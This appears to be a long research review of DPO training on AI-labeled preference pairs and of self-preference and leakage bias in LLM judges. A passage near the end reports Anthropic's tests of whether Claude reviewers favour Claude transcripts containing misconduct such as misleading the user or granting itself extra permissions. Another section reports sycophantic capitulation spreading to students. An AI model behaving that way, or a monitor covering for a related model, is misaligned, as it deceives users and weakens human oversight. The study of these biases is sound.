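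The student, an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished Tülu's SFT stage, started at an average of 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training on Tülu's own preference data raised the average to 63.0, and training on the rule-labeled pairs raised it to 63.4, even though GPT-4o rated the chosen answers in Tülu's data at 4.44 out of 5 on average and those by Qwen 3B at 3.98. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised the student to 59.3, although the 1.5B model scored only 45.8.

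The team then built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The student's score rose with the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered mainly up to the student's own level. Training on two of the datasets made the student worse. Both used the 72B model's answers as the chosen ones, with rejected answers from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. During that training, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO can make good behavior less likely when both answers are much better than the student's.

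*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) takes the opposite view, that the quality of the chosen answers fundamentally limits what DPO can achieve. It argues that a student can't reasonably be expected to write much better answers than the chosen ones, and that once the two answers differ enough, making the rejected one worse helps little. The leveling-off supports the second point. The first is hard to reconcile with a student that scored 57.2 and improved when trained on chosen answers from a model that scored 45.8, though it gained less than the size of the gap would predict.

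Geng and colleagues found that DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model improved the student more than SFT on answers from the 72B model. This seems to directly contradict Sharma and colleagues, but the students in the two studies had different prior training. Sharma and colleagues started from base models, which had a lot to learn from GPT-4's answers. The Tülu student had already been trained to imitate answers by people and by GPT-4o, and Geng and colleagues note that this may have left little for further SFT to add. Imitation may help most early in training, before preference pairs become the better use of the same text.

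### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove that a quality gap can be enough in logistic regression, where a model far simpler than a language model sorts inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of d random numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space, and its correct class depends on which side of a flat boundary the point lies. An arrow θ* at right angles to the boundary describes the correct rule. The student and two teachers each have their own arrow, and a model's error rate is the angle between its arrow and θ* divided by 180 degrees. A student that is right 80 percent of the time is therefore 36 degrees off, and teachers that are right 70 and 60 percent of the time are 54 and 72 degrees off.

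For each input, training raises the probability of the better teacher's answer and lowers that of the worse teacher's. If the teachers agree, the two changes cancel and the student learns nothing. The student learns only from their disagreements, and on average those move it along the difference

θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖,

where θ_c belongs to the better teacher and θ_r to the worse one. Along θ*, this difference has a length of cos 54° − cos 72°, or about 0.28. The number is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the more accurate one, however poor both are.

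The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors, and these can do harm if they resemble the student's own. Writing α for the cosine of the angle between a model's arrow and θ*, with α₀ for the student, the student starts to improve if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · (overlap between the student's error and the difference in the teachers' errors).

In the example, the left side is about 0.10. The right side depends on chance, but the overlap is usually tiny because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With these three accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of randomly drawn teacher pairs would improve the student. But training has to stop in time, because a student that keeps moving along the difference eventually takes on the teachers' errors too.

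The assumption of randomness is the weak point in applying this to language models. Models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may well overlap. Two particular models also differ consistently in ways unrelated to quality, such as answer length.

### What else the pairs teach

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that these consistent differences can spoil the method. The team started with the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute. Many models had written the answers in this data, and a language model had ranked them. All six students trained on it improved on average. The team then replaced the answers with new pairs, in which Qwen3-4B always wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Three of the students got worse, and the other three did not change or gained much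 less than before. Answers from other pairs of models worked little better. OLMo 2 1B itself gained 4.8 points on four benchmarks with the original data, but lost 0.1 points on average when all the answers came from a single pair of models.

Their explanation starts with a surface feature such as a bulleted list. Suppose the chosen model uses it in a share p_c of its answers and the rejected model in a share p_r. Someone who looks only at that feature can then pick out the chosen answer with an accuracy of

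1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2.

Suppose 80 percent of the chosen responses and 30 percent of the rejected ones contain lists. Picking the response with a list, and guessing at random when both or neither have one, then identifies the chosen response 75 percent of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower that accuracy. The student can achieve much of the reduction in DPO loss by learning to write lists.

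The actual data contained many such shortcuts. Qwen3-4B's answer was the longer one in 82 percent of pairs, compared with 55 percent for the chosen answers in the original data. One pair of OLMo 2 models wrote answers of similar length, but a simple classifier given only the formatting of their answers to math problems still ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83 percent of the time. For another pair of models, picked as an extreme case, the figure was 100 percent. During training, the students also separated chosen from rejected answers about 27 points more accurately than with the original data, without a matching gain on benchmarks.

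Using more writers helped somewhat, even without a labeler. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and drew the two answers in each pair from different tiers. The average gain rose from 0.8 points with single pairs of writers to 2.0 for Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2 1.5B. A third student improved slightly and a fourth not at all. These results were all still well below those from the original, AI-labeled data. The labeler's judgment may explain some of the shortfall, but the two datasets also paired writers differently, and their pools of writers were only roughly the same.

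The theory behind the remedy assumes that the labeler responds only to quality. If the labeler favored long answers, length would again predict the label, no matter how many models wrote the answers.

It is still unclear why Geng and colleagues succeeded where Curci and colleagues failed. Length may be part of the explanation, since the chosen answers in Geng and colleagues' best dataset were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. It can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo 2 pairs failed even though their answers didn't differ in length. Particular pairs of writers can also give poor results for other reasons. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that preferring a 7B search model's answers to those of its 3B version lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on a test of multi-step questions.

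Sometimes the training setup is at fault. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts of the network, the "experts", process each piece of text. Its developers trained it with DPO on the preference pairs from OLMo 3's reasoning model, but at first this made it less accurate. The mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts had been sending 54 percent of the text pieces to a different top expert than before. After the developers switched these mechanisms off, DPO on the same pairs improved the model's answers and preserved its reasoning.

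Students can also pick up behavior that never appears in the pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. After SFT, OLMo 3 7B did so 12 percent of the time. Training it on pairs in which Qwen3-32B's response was always labeled better than Qwen3-0.6B's raised this to 35 percent, while training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6 percent. The researchers found no example of the behavior in the data. But Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and across 15 students trained on different pairs of writers, the ratio between the two writers' rates predicted the student's rate well (R² = 0.76).

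With the text held fixed, the labels alone raised the student's rate of giving in from almost zero to a third, although nobody had judged any answer for sycophancy. The labels determined which answers training favored, and the differences between the two writers determined what the student learned from that preference. SFT on the chosen answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. The pairs that a GPT model had judged, which came from 23 different writers, also had less than half the effect of the full dataset.

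Geng and colleagues saw something similar in safety tests. Their student's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after it was trained to prefer Qwen 3B's answers to Qwen 1.5B's. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. But training on Tülu's own data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the training prompts may account for much of the drop.

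### What is left for the labeler

Geng and colleagues ran one test that kept the answers fixed and changed only the labels. They had GPT-4o label the pairs written by Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B, and it agreed with the size rule on 80.5 percent of them. Students trained on the two sets of labels averaged almost the same score, 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the size rule's. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels scored higher on truthfulness (62.4 against 57.7) and slightly lower on mathematics.

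The student trained on GPT-4o's labels also wrote longer answers, averaging about 200 extra characters on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following. Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o passed on AI judges' well-known preference for length. So GPT-4o's judgment added nothing measurable to the student's average skill but probably affected its style. GPT-4o had little room to do more in this experiment, because one writer was clearly better than the other and the rule was already right most of the time. A labeler can contribute more when the answers are closer in quality.

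In mathematics, labelling the correct solution as the preferred one matters less than one would expect. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Nemotron-4B write solutions to 3,500 problems and trained Nemotron-8B on four kinds of pair. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised Nemotron-8B's average score from about 71.1 to 73.0. The average also rose, to at least 71.9, when the incorrect solution was preferred, when both solutions were correct, and when both were wrong.

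This is hard to explain as learning from the labels. At the start of DPO, a label and its reverse push the student in opposite directions, so they can't both help for the same reason. Some of the gain may come from effects that any DPO training would have on this student, and some may be chance, since the four results are so close. Lee, Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of what the student learns lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer.

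The labeler's job would then be to choose which pairs are worth training on. The same team had a language model rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as whether each step follows from the one before, and kept only the pairs with the largest differences in ratings. Training on as few as 5,000 of these matched or beat training on all 16,500. An answer key can't be used to select pairs this way, because it can only separate a right answer from a wrong one. When *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* checked its size-labeled pairs against known answers, only 18 to 24 percent could be separated, and in most of the others both answers were wrong.

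*Olmo 3* describes a released model that combines these methods. For the reasoning version, the team found that further SFT on Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the model worse, so they paired the same kind of text with text from Qwen3-0.6B and trained on the pairs with DPO. The 32B Olmo model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 to 70.7, and its score on a coding test rose from 75.8 to 81.9, while one measure of instruction-following fell from 83.9 to 80.6. No labeler compared these answers, partly because few open models show their reasoning, which made it hard to assemble a varied pool of writers. For the version without long reasoning, the team reports that AI-judged pairs and size-labeled pairs each added something the other lacked. The judged pairs also included text by other writers, so this result doesn't show how much the judging itself contributed.

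The labeler's effect should be easiest to see when the student writes all the answers itself. In OLMo 3's last stage, reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B scores the student's new answers to general chat prompts from 0 to 1. The student trains on no other model's text in this stage, although it already learned from Qwen3-32B's writing in the DPO stage. The team also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so small differences between Qwen3-32B's scores are not magnified.

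But chat makes up only about a fifth of the prompts, and on the rest the model is rewarded for correct mathematics, working code and following instructions exactly. Over this stage, the 32B model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 78.6 to 74.2 and the 7B model's rose from 50.6 to 52.1, and neither change can be attributed to the judge alone. The clearest evidence is still Google's 2023 trial, in which a student model improved at helpful dialogue after training only on scores from a copy of its own starting model.

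## Do AI labelers favor their own writing?

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored some of its own answers, and in several of Sharma and colleagues' experiments it chose between its own answer and a student's. If a model favors its own writing regardless of quality, which researchers call self-preference, its labels will push students toward its style. Researchers distinguish this from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by other models or people. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model may favor a certain style, and therefore its own answers, without recognizing that it wrote them.

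Most studies of self-preference only record which text a model, called the judge, chooses, and don't train a student on those choices. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested self-preference and self-recognition in nearly the same way. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain human-written summaries. The judge then saw one of its own summaries and one by another model or a person, without names. They asked the judge which summary was better to measure self-preference, and which one it had written to measure self-recognition. The score was the probability the judge gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders because swapping the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25 percent of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58 percent and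 Llama 2's in 89 percent. In a second version, the judge saw a single summary and either rated it from 1 to 5 or said whether it had written it.

In the pairwise version, all three models favored their own summaries, most strongly over human ones. The team had no human ratings of quality, but they could compare the judges' scores. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's. If the two judges agree on quality and neither is biased, GPT-3.5 should give its own summaries 0.3. Instead, the two scores added up to more than 1 for each pair of judges. This can't be explained by one model writing better summaries and both judges recognizing it. Each model may still be writing to its own taste and then judging by it.

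GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others 73.5 percent of the time. Llama 2 could do so only when the other summary was written by a human. When shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 identified authors much better than chance, and it rarely answered that a summary was its own, even when it was.

### Does recognition cause preference?

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using pairs of summaries of 500 articles labeled to show which one the model had written. Both models then identified their own summaries with more than 90 percent accuracy. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, including when the team trained on one news dataset and tested on another.

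Fine-tuning might also have earned the models more votes by making their summaries better, but judges preferred the fine-tuned models' summaries to the originals with an average probability of only 0.46. The team also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths or vowel counts of two summaries, and these models fell on the same line.

The team deliberately changed recognition and preference changed with it, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of three unrelated models would be. But the team says the correlation doesn't prove the cause. Both scores measure how confidently a model picks its own summary from two options, and fine-tuning made the models more confident in general. A model trained on one two-option question across hundreds of articles might also carry its answer over to the other question. That would link the two scores in the fine-tuned models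 without showing why an ordinary model prefers its own text. The results from unrelated tasks are ambiguous in the same way, because they show that something other than training on recognition can change the two scores together.

The link within individual pairs was less consistent. After the full fine-tuning, the correlation between the two kinds of confidence rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 on XSUM but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2.

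The team also tried naming the author of each summary. On XSUM, swapping the names made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switch to the summary with their own name on it. It made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or with Llama 2 as the judge.

### Deserved and undeserved preference

A strong model often should prefer its own answer, because it is often the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used math problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programming tasks, where an answer key or a test program can show which answers are correct. Eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the team looked at the pairs with exactly one correct answer.

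When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to a math problem, that solution was correct 96.6 percent of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other one was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs with exactly one correct solution, the model's own is correct in 950. If it chooses its own in 940 of those and in 43 of the other 50, it chooses its own solution in 86 percent of the pairs where it is wrong, but about 96 percent of the 983 solutions of its own that it chooses are correct.

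Models that solved more of the tasks also judged answers to them more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When their own answers were wrong, these models were also more likely to favor them, at least on the math and knowledge questions.

Because open-ended tasks have no answer key, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. On 500 general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3 percent against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama put Qwen's win rate at 50.0 percent. The panel put it at 54.5 percent, which means Qwen slightly undervalued its own answers and Llama overvalued its own by 4.5 points. Without the panel, Qwen would have seemed to favor itself.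 The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs, so a gap of a few points may come from the panel's own errors.

The smallest models were the most biased by this measure. Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B by 2.1. But any judge that can't tell good answers from bad will also look biased by this measure. If the panel gives a small model 5 percent of the wins against a strong opponent, and the small model picks winners at random, it will give itself 50 percent and seem to favor itself by 45 points.

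### A control for questions the judge cannot answer

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this problem. They looked only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than another model's, and asked how the judge would have treated a bad answer to the same question that it hadn't written.

Suppose a reference model correctly answers 12 to a math problem, the judge answers 15, and two other models answer 15 and 18. The judge compares its own solution with the reference and gives its own a probability of 0.50. It compares each of the other wrong solutions with the same reference and gives them 0.48 and 0.42, an average of 0.45. The judge's self-preference is 0.50 − 0.45, or 0.05. Without the control, the whole 0.50 would count as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues average these differences over all the questions for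 each judge and dataset, then use a paired t-test to check whether the average is above zero.

They applied the control to their reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by both Chen teams, with a total of 37,448 pairs. Only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44 percent showed no bias or a negative one. In the table, which gives some of the results, the middle column is the average probability, in percent, that a judge gave to its own worse answer. The last column is how much higher this was than the probability it gave to other models' worse answers.

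| Judge and dataset | Own worse answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, knowledge questions | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge questions | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, knowledge questions | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, math | 21.4 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general instructions | 22.3 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5 | 22.9 |
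| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM summaries | 50.0 | −19.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had looked biased against the panel, gave its own bad answers almost exactly the same probability as other bad answers, so it had evidently been guessing. The bias that remained was mostly in larger models. On the knowledge questions, it rose steadily with size in the Qwen family, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. It also remained on general instructions, on questions that test truthfulness and, more weakly, in translation. It mostly disappeared in math. Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20 points there, but that figure is based on only 20 questions because the model gave few wrong answers.

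With this control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no self-preference on summaries, the task on which Panickssery and colleagues had first linked self-preference to self-recognition. The judges rated their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points lower than other models' inferior ones. The gap may be this large because the other summaries were better, since the control requires both summaries to be worse than the reference but not equally bad. The general pattern doesn't seem to depend on such differences in quality. Judges and the models that stood in for them had similar win rates overall, and the results were much the same when the team used only stand-ins that had given the same wrong answer as the judge.

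The control isolates a judge's preference for its own answers and removes everything else, including any bias that applies to all models alike, so the 10.4 percent is not the share of the problem that matters for training. For example, if a judge overrates long, confident answers from every model, the control subtracts that bias entirely, but a student trained on the judge's labels would still learn to write long, confident answers. Labels that a judge assigns by guessing are mostly noise and do less lasting harm. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges were about as uncertain when comparing other models' bad answers as when comparing their own. This is consistent with guessing but doesn't show how much of the other 90 percent guessing explains.

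### Self-preference with rubrics

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether 12 judges favor their own answers even when a rubric divides the judgment into yes-or-no questions. They used criteria that a program can check and counted how often a judge passed an answer on a criterion that the answer had failed. Their measure is the rate of such errors on the judge's own answers divided by the rate on answers from unrelated model families. A judge that wrongly passes 15 percent of its own failures and 10 percent of those from unrelated families has a ratio of 1.5.

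With simple instructions, such as a ban on commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The ratios were larger on a coding benchmark, where each criterion was whether a program would pass a certain test. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B, and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so the errors behind its ratio were fairly rare.

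To check whether strong models' mistakes are just harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often the 12 judges had been right about them and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, where it could easily be chance. Because this grouping measures how difficult a program is for judges in general, it can't rule out that a model overlooks the same special case when judging its program as it did when writing it. This would raise the ratio even if the model didn't prefer its own text, and the model's labels would still reward the mistake.

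To test subjective criteria, the team used HealthBench, which grades replies to medical questions against doctors' rubrics. They had no correct verdicts, so they compared each judge with the majority vote of five models. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, they found that GPT-5 overscored its own replies by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. The Llama judges showed no strong bias toward their own family. GPT-5 wasn't one of the five voters, so its 4.6 points may partly reflect different standards for a good medical reply. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, and stronger on criteria that subtract points than on those that add them.

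On the simple instructions, judges also favored themselves much more when comparing two answers than when rating one answer or checking it against a rubric. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison makes it easier for a judge to recognize its own answer. If so, the pairwise choices that labelers make for DPO are the most vulnerable to self-preference.

### What wording and shared training data contribute

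AI judges favor their own answers partly because of the wording. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, with little change to the content. Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training overrated its own answers by 18.7 points before the rewriting and 7.2 after. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figure fell from 8.4 to 5.9. The remaining overrating may come from the content of the answers, or from judges too weak to tell which was better.

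Models can also prefer different writing because they were trained on different examples. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations and had each judge its own answers against the other's. Llama then overrated its own answers by 2.1 points and Qwen by 1.1, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their makers had trained on different data. Two judges that have learned to write alike have less of their own style to favor, but their agreement doesn't show that either judges well.

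Another proposed cause is familiarity. A judge may favor any text to which it assigns a high probability, which usually includes its own. The evidence for this is weak so far. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference correlated with a judge's ability to recognize its own answers and with the length of those answers, but less with the probability the judge assigned to them.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on selections that reflect a model's taste but contain none of its own phrasing. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. All ten models then rated all 300 selections from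 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made them.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average. GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points above the rest, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points below. But GPT-5.5 might have made better selections, so the team adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also left out two judges that had given nearly everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but this was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed the effect to differ from judge to judge. The judges differed a great deal, which matters more for training than the average does, because a developer often relies on a single labeler.

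### When the judge is told who the author is

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The attribution was false half the time. For each judge, they matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had rated about equally in the blind test.

The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on the 7-point scale when it was described as the judge's own. Its actual source had no measurable effect. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 points for selections described as its own and left the others almost unchanged. GPT-5.5 did the opposite, lowering its scores by 0.34 points for selections described as another model's. Six judges showed both effects. The team repeated the test on 90 research proposals after Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in one style. Proposals described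 as the judge's own gained 0.20 points overall on a 10-point scale. They scored higher on novelty and excitement but 0.12 points lower on feasibility.

Anthropic uses Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models' behavior, and a reviewer that is lenient toward them could hide a problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released in April only to selected partners, describes a test for this bias. The tested model read transcripts of an AI agent at work and scored how safely the agent had behaved on a ten-point scale. Some transcripts included misconduct, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The prompt named either Claude or another company's model as the agent, but all the transcripts came from a small Claude model that was not among those tested. The bias is the difference between the scores under the two names.

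Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favored transcripts labeled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was under 0.1 points and not statistically significant. Smaller models showed more favoritism. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient toward Claude, especially when the system prompt reminded it that it was Claude, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favoritism in three of four versions of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, again includes a self-preference evaluation, now in a chapter on how far readers can trust the alignment results. The table of contents of Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists no such evaluation.

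These tests change the author's name in the prompt but keep the text the same, so they measure the effect of the name on the score and can't detect a preference for the way Claude writes or reasons. This limit matters for the Mythos Preview card, which used Claude Opus 4.6 to score how well Mythos Preview followed Anthropic's constitution. The card warns that a model may get better scores just because it reasons like its grader, then cites an earlier self-preference test as grounds for thinking the effect is small. If that test also worked by naming the author, it provides little evidence about the effect of shared reasoning.

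For preference labels, a test without names is usually closer to what happens in training. The labeler in Constitutional AI saw two answers marked (A) and (B). A test with names is more relevant when a system tells a model that it is grading or revising its own work. But leaving out the name doesn't make the author anonymous. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude models imitated users' messages in coding sessions and then tried to tell the imitations from the real messages. More capable models did this more accurately, because their ability to spot imitations had improved faster than their ability to write them. This test compared AI writing with human writing, and telling one model's text from another's may be harder.

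### From a biased choice to a trained student

A labeler's bias can affect training only if the answers it compares differ in the feature it favors. In the Bradley-Terry model, suppose the labeler adds a bonus b for some feature, such as a habitual phrase of its own. The probability that it prefers answer A to answer B is then

σ(q(A) − q(B) + b[f(A) − f(B)]),

where q is the quality of an answer and f is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. When both answers have it, or neither does, the bonus drops out.

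Authorship is one such feature. In Google's trial with a labeler that was a copy of the student's starting model, the student wrote all the answers, so authorship gave none of them an advantage. But the answers still varied in style. If a student uses one of the labeler's favorite phrases in 10 percent of its answers, 18 percent of its answer pairs will contain the phrase exactly once, and in those pairs the labeler will favor the answer that has it. The student can therefore drift toward the labeler's style without training on any text the labeler wrote, but it can't learn a phrase from the labels if it never uses that phrase itself.

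If the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers were all equally likely to be drawn, about 12 percent of its pairs include an answer by GPT-4, the labeler. In 10,000 such pairs, 1,200 would include an answer by GPT-4. If that answer were the worse one in 300 of them, a self-preference of 10 points, which is in the range that Roytburg and colleagues found for several larger judges, would add 30 wrong labels, or 0.3 percent of the total. Under the same assumptions, it would add 250 wrong labels if the labeler had written one answer in every pair, as when Sharma and colleagues used the same model as teacher and labeler. The true effect could be larger, because the control covers only pairs in which the judge's answer was worse, not those in which the two answers were equally good.

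None of these studies trained a student on the judge's choices, so we don't know how much of the judge's self-preference a student would pick up. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make students exploit their labeler's errors sooner, but they leave testing this to future work. Researchers could test directly whether self-preference carries over by collecting pairs of answers, one by GPT and one by Claude, having each model label every pair, and training one copy of a student on each set of labels. If it does carry over, each copy should write more like the model that labeled its data.

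The closest existing evidence comes from Geng and colleagues, who trained a student model on GPT-4o's preference labels and found that it gave longer answers. But GPT-4o can't have been favoring its own writing, because Qwen models wrote all the text in the pairs it labeled.

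## When the teacher and the evaluator are related

A student model trained to imitate GPT-4o's answers writes somewhat like GPT-4o. If GPT-4o then grades the student, its bias toward its own writing may raise the student's score, even though GPT-4o didn't write the answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect.

They define preference leakage by comparing two evaluators that judge answers equally well, only one of which is related to the teacher. Leakage occurs when the related evaluator scores the student higher because of features such as style, format or wording that the student picked up from the teacher. The teacher and the evaluator can be related in three ways. They can be the same model, or one can have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output. They can also belong to the same family, such as the GPT models, whose members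 usually share a design and much of their training data.

### Teachers grading their own students

Li and colleagues drew 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. They used SFT to train one copy of each student model, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They started from the pretrained versions because the instruction-tuned ones might already have learned from some other model's text. The teachers then served as evaluators, comparing the students' answers two at a time on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0.

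To see how the preference leakage score works, suppose student A beats student B 60 percent of the time when A's teacher grades them and 50 percent when B's teacher does. A's average win rate is 55 percent, and its win rate under its own teacher is 5 points higher, or 9.1 percent above the average. B wins 50 percent under its own teacher and 40 percent under A's, so its average is 45 percent and its win rate under its own teacher is 11.1 percent above that. The score is the mean of the two percentages, 10.1 percent.

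Without ties, the formula simplifies to

score = d / [4p(1 − p)],

where d is the difference between the two evaluators' win rates for student A (0.10 in the example) and p is the average of those win rates (0.55). For evenly matched students the score is simply the difference. A lopsided match inflates it, so that the same 10-point difference would give a score of 28 percent if A won 90 percent of the time on average.

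In one actual comparison, on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's 55.1 percent of the time, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student only 36.8 percent of the time. Each student therefore won when its own teacher was the evaluator, and the score was 18.4 percent.

The table gives the scores in percent, averaged over the two benchmarks. The pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from an additional experiment.

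| Teachers that also evaluate | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5 | 0.9 |

On Arena-Hard, the scores for the Gemini and GPT-4o pair and the Gemini and Llama pair were significantly above zero, but those for the GPT-4o and Llama pair were not. Three repetitions of the Mistral experiment gave similar results. But when the team reworded the evaluators' instructions, the Arena-Hard score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7 to 38.7 percent, so a difference of a few points between two conditions means little.

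### What a high score can mean

The score measures how much more each evaluator favors its own student than the other evaluator does when both judge the same answers. A student that is simply better wins more often under both evaluators, which doesn't raise the score much unless the match becomes very lopsided. But we can't tell from the score which evaluator is wrong, or whether either is. If one model writes and values thorough answers while the other writes and values brief ones, each will prefer its own student, though both may have reasonable standards.

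Three people compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to their majority votes, Gemini favored its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. This ordering partly explains why GPT-4o and Llama show almost no leakage as a pair. If each evaluator added a fixed bonus to its own student's win rate, a pair's score would be roughly the sum of the two bonuses. The first three Mistral scores in the table would then imply a bonus of about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama.

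The Claude results don't fit this account. If the bonuses were fixed, Gemini's score with Claude would be about 16 points higher than GPT-4o's, but it is only 1.4 points higher. The amount of leakage must also depend on how the two teachers differ. GPT-4o and Llama may write alike or share standards, though the experiment didn't test this.

The score also doesn't measure a student's values. It could be high for a student that learned Gemini's headings and sentence rhythm but none of its opinions, and zero for a student that absorbed its political views if no test question touched on politics. To detect a change in values, researchers need to test the student's values before and after training, using an evaluator unrelated to the teacher.

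### Closer and more distant relatives

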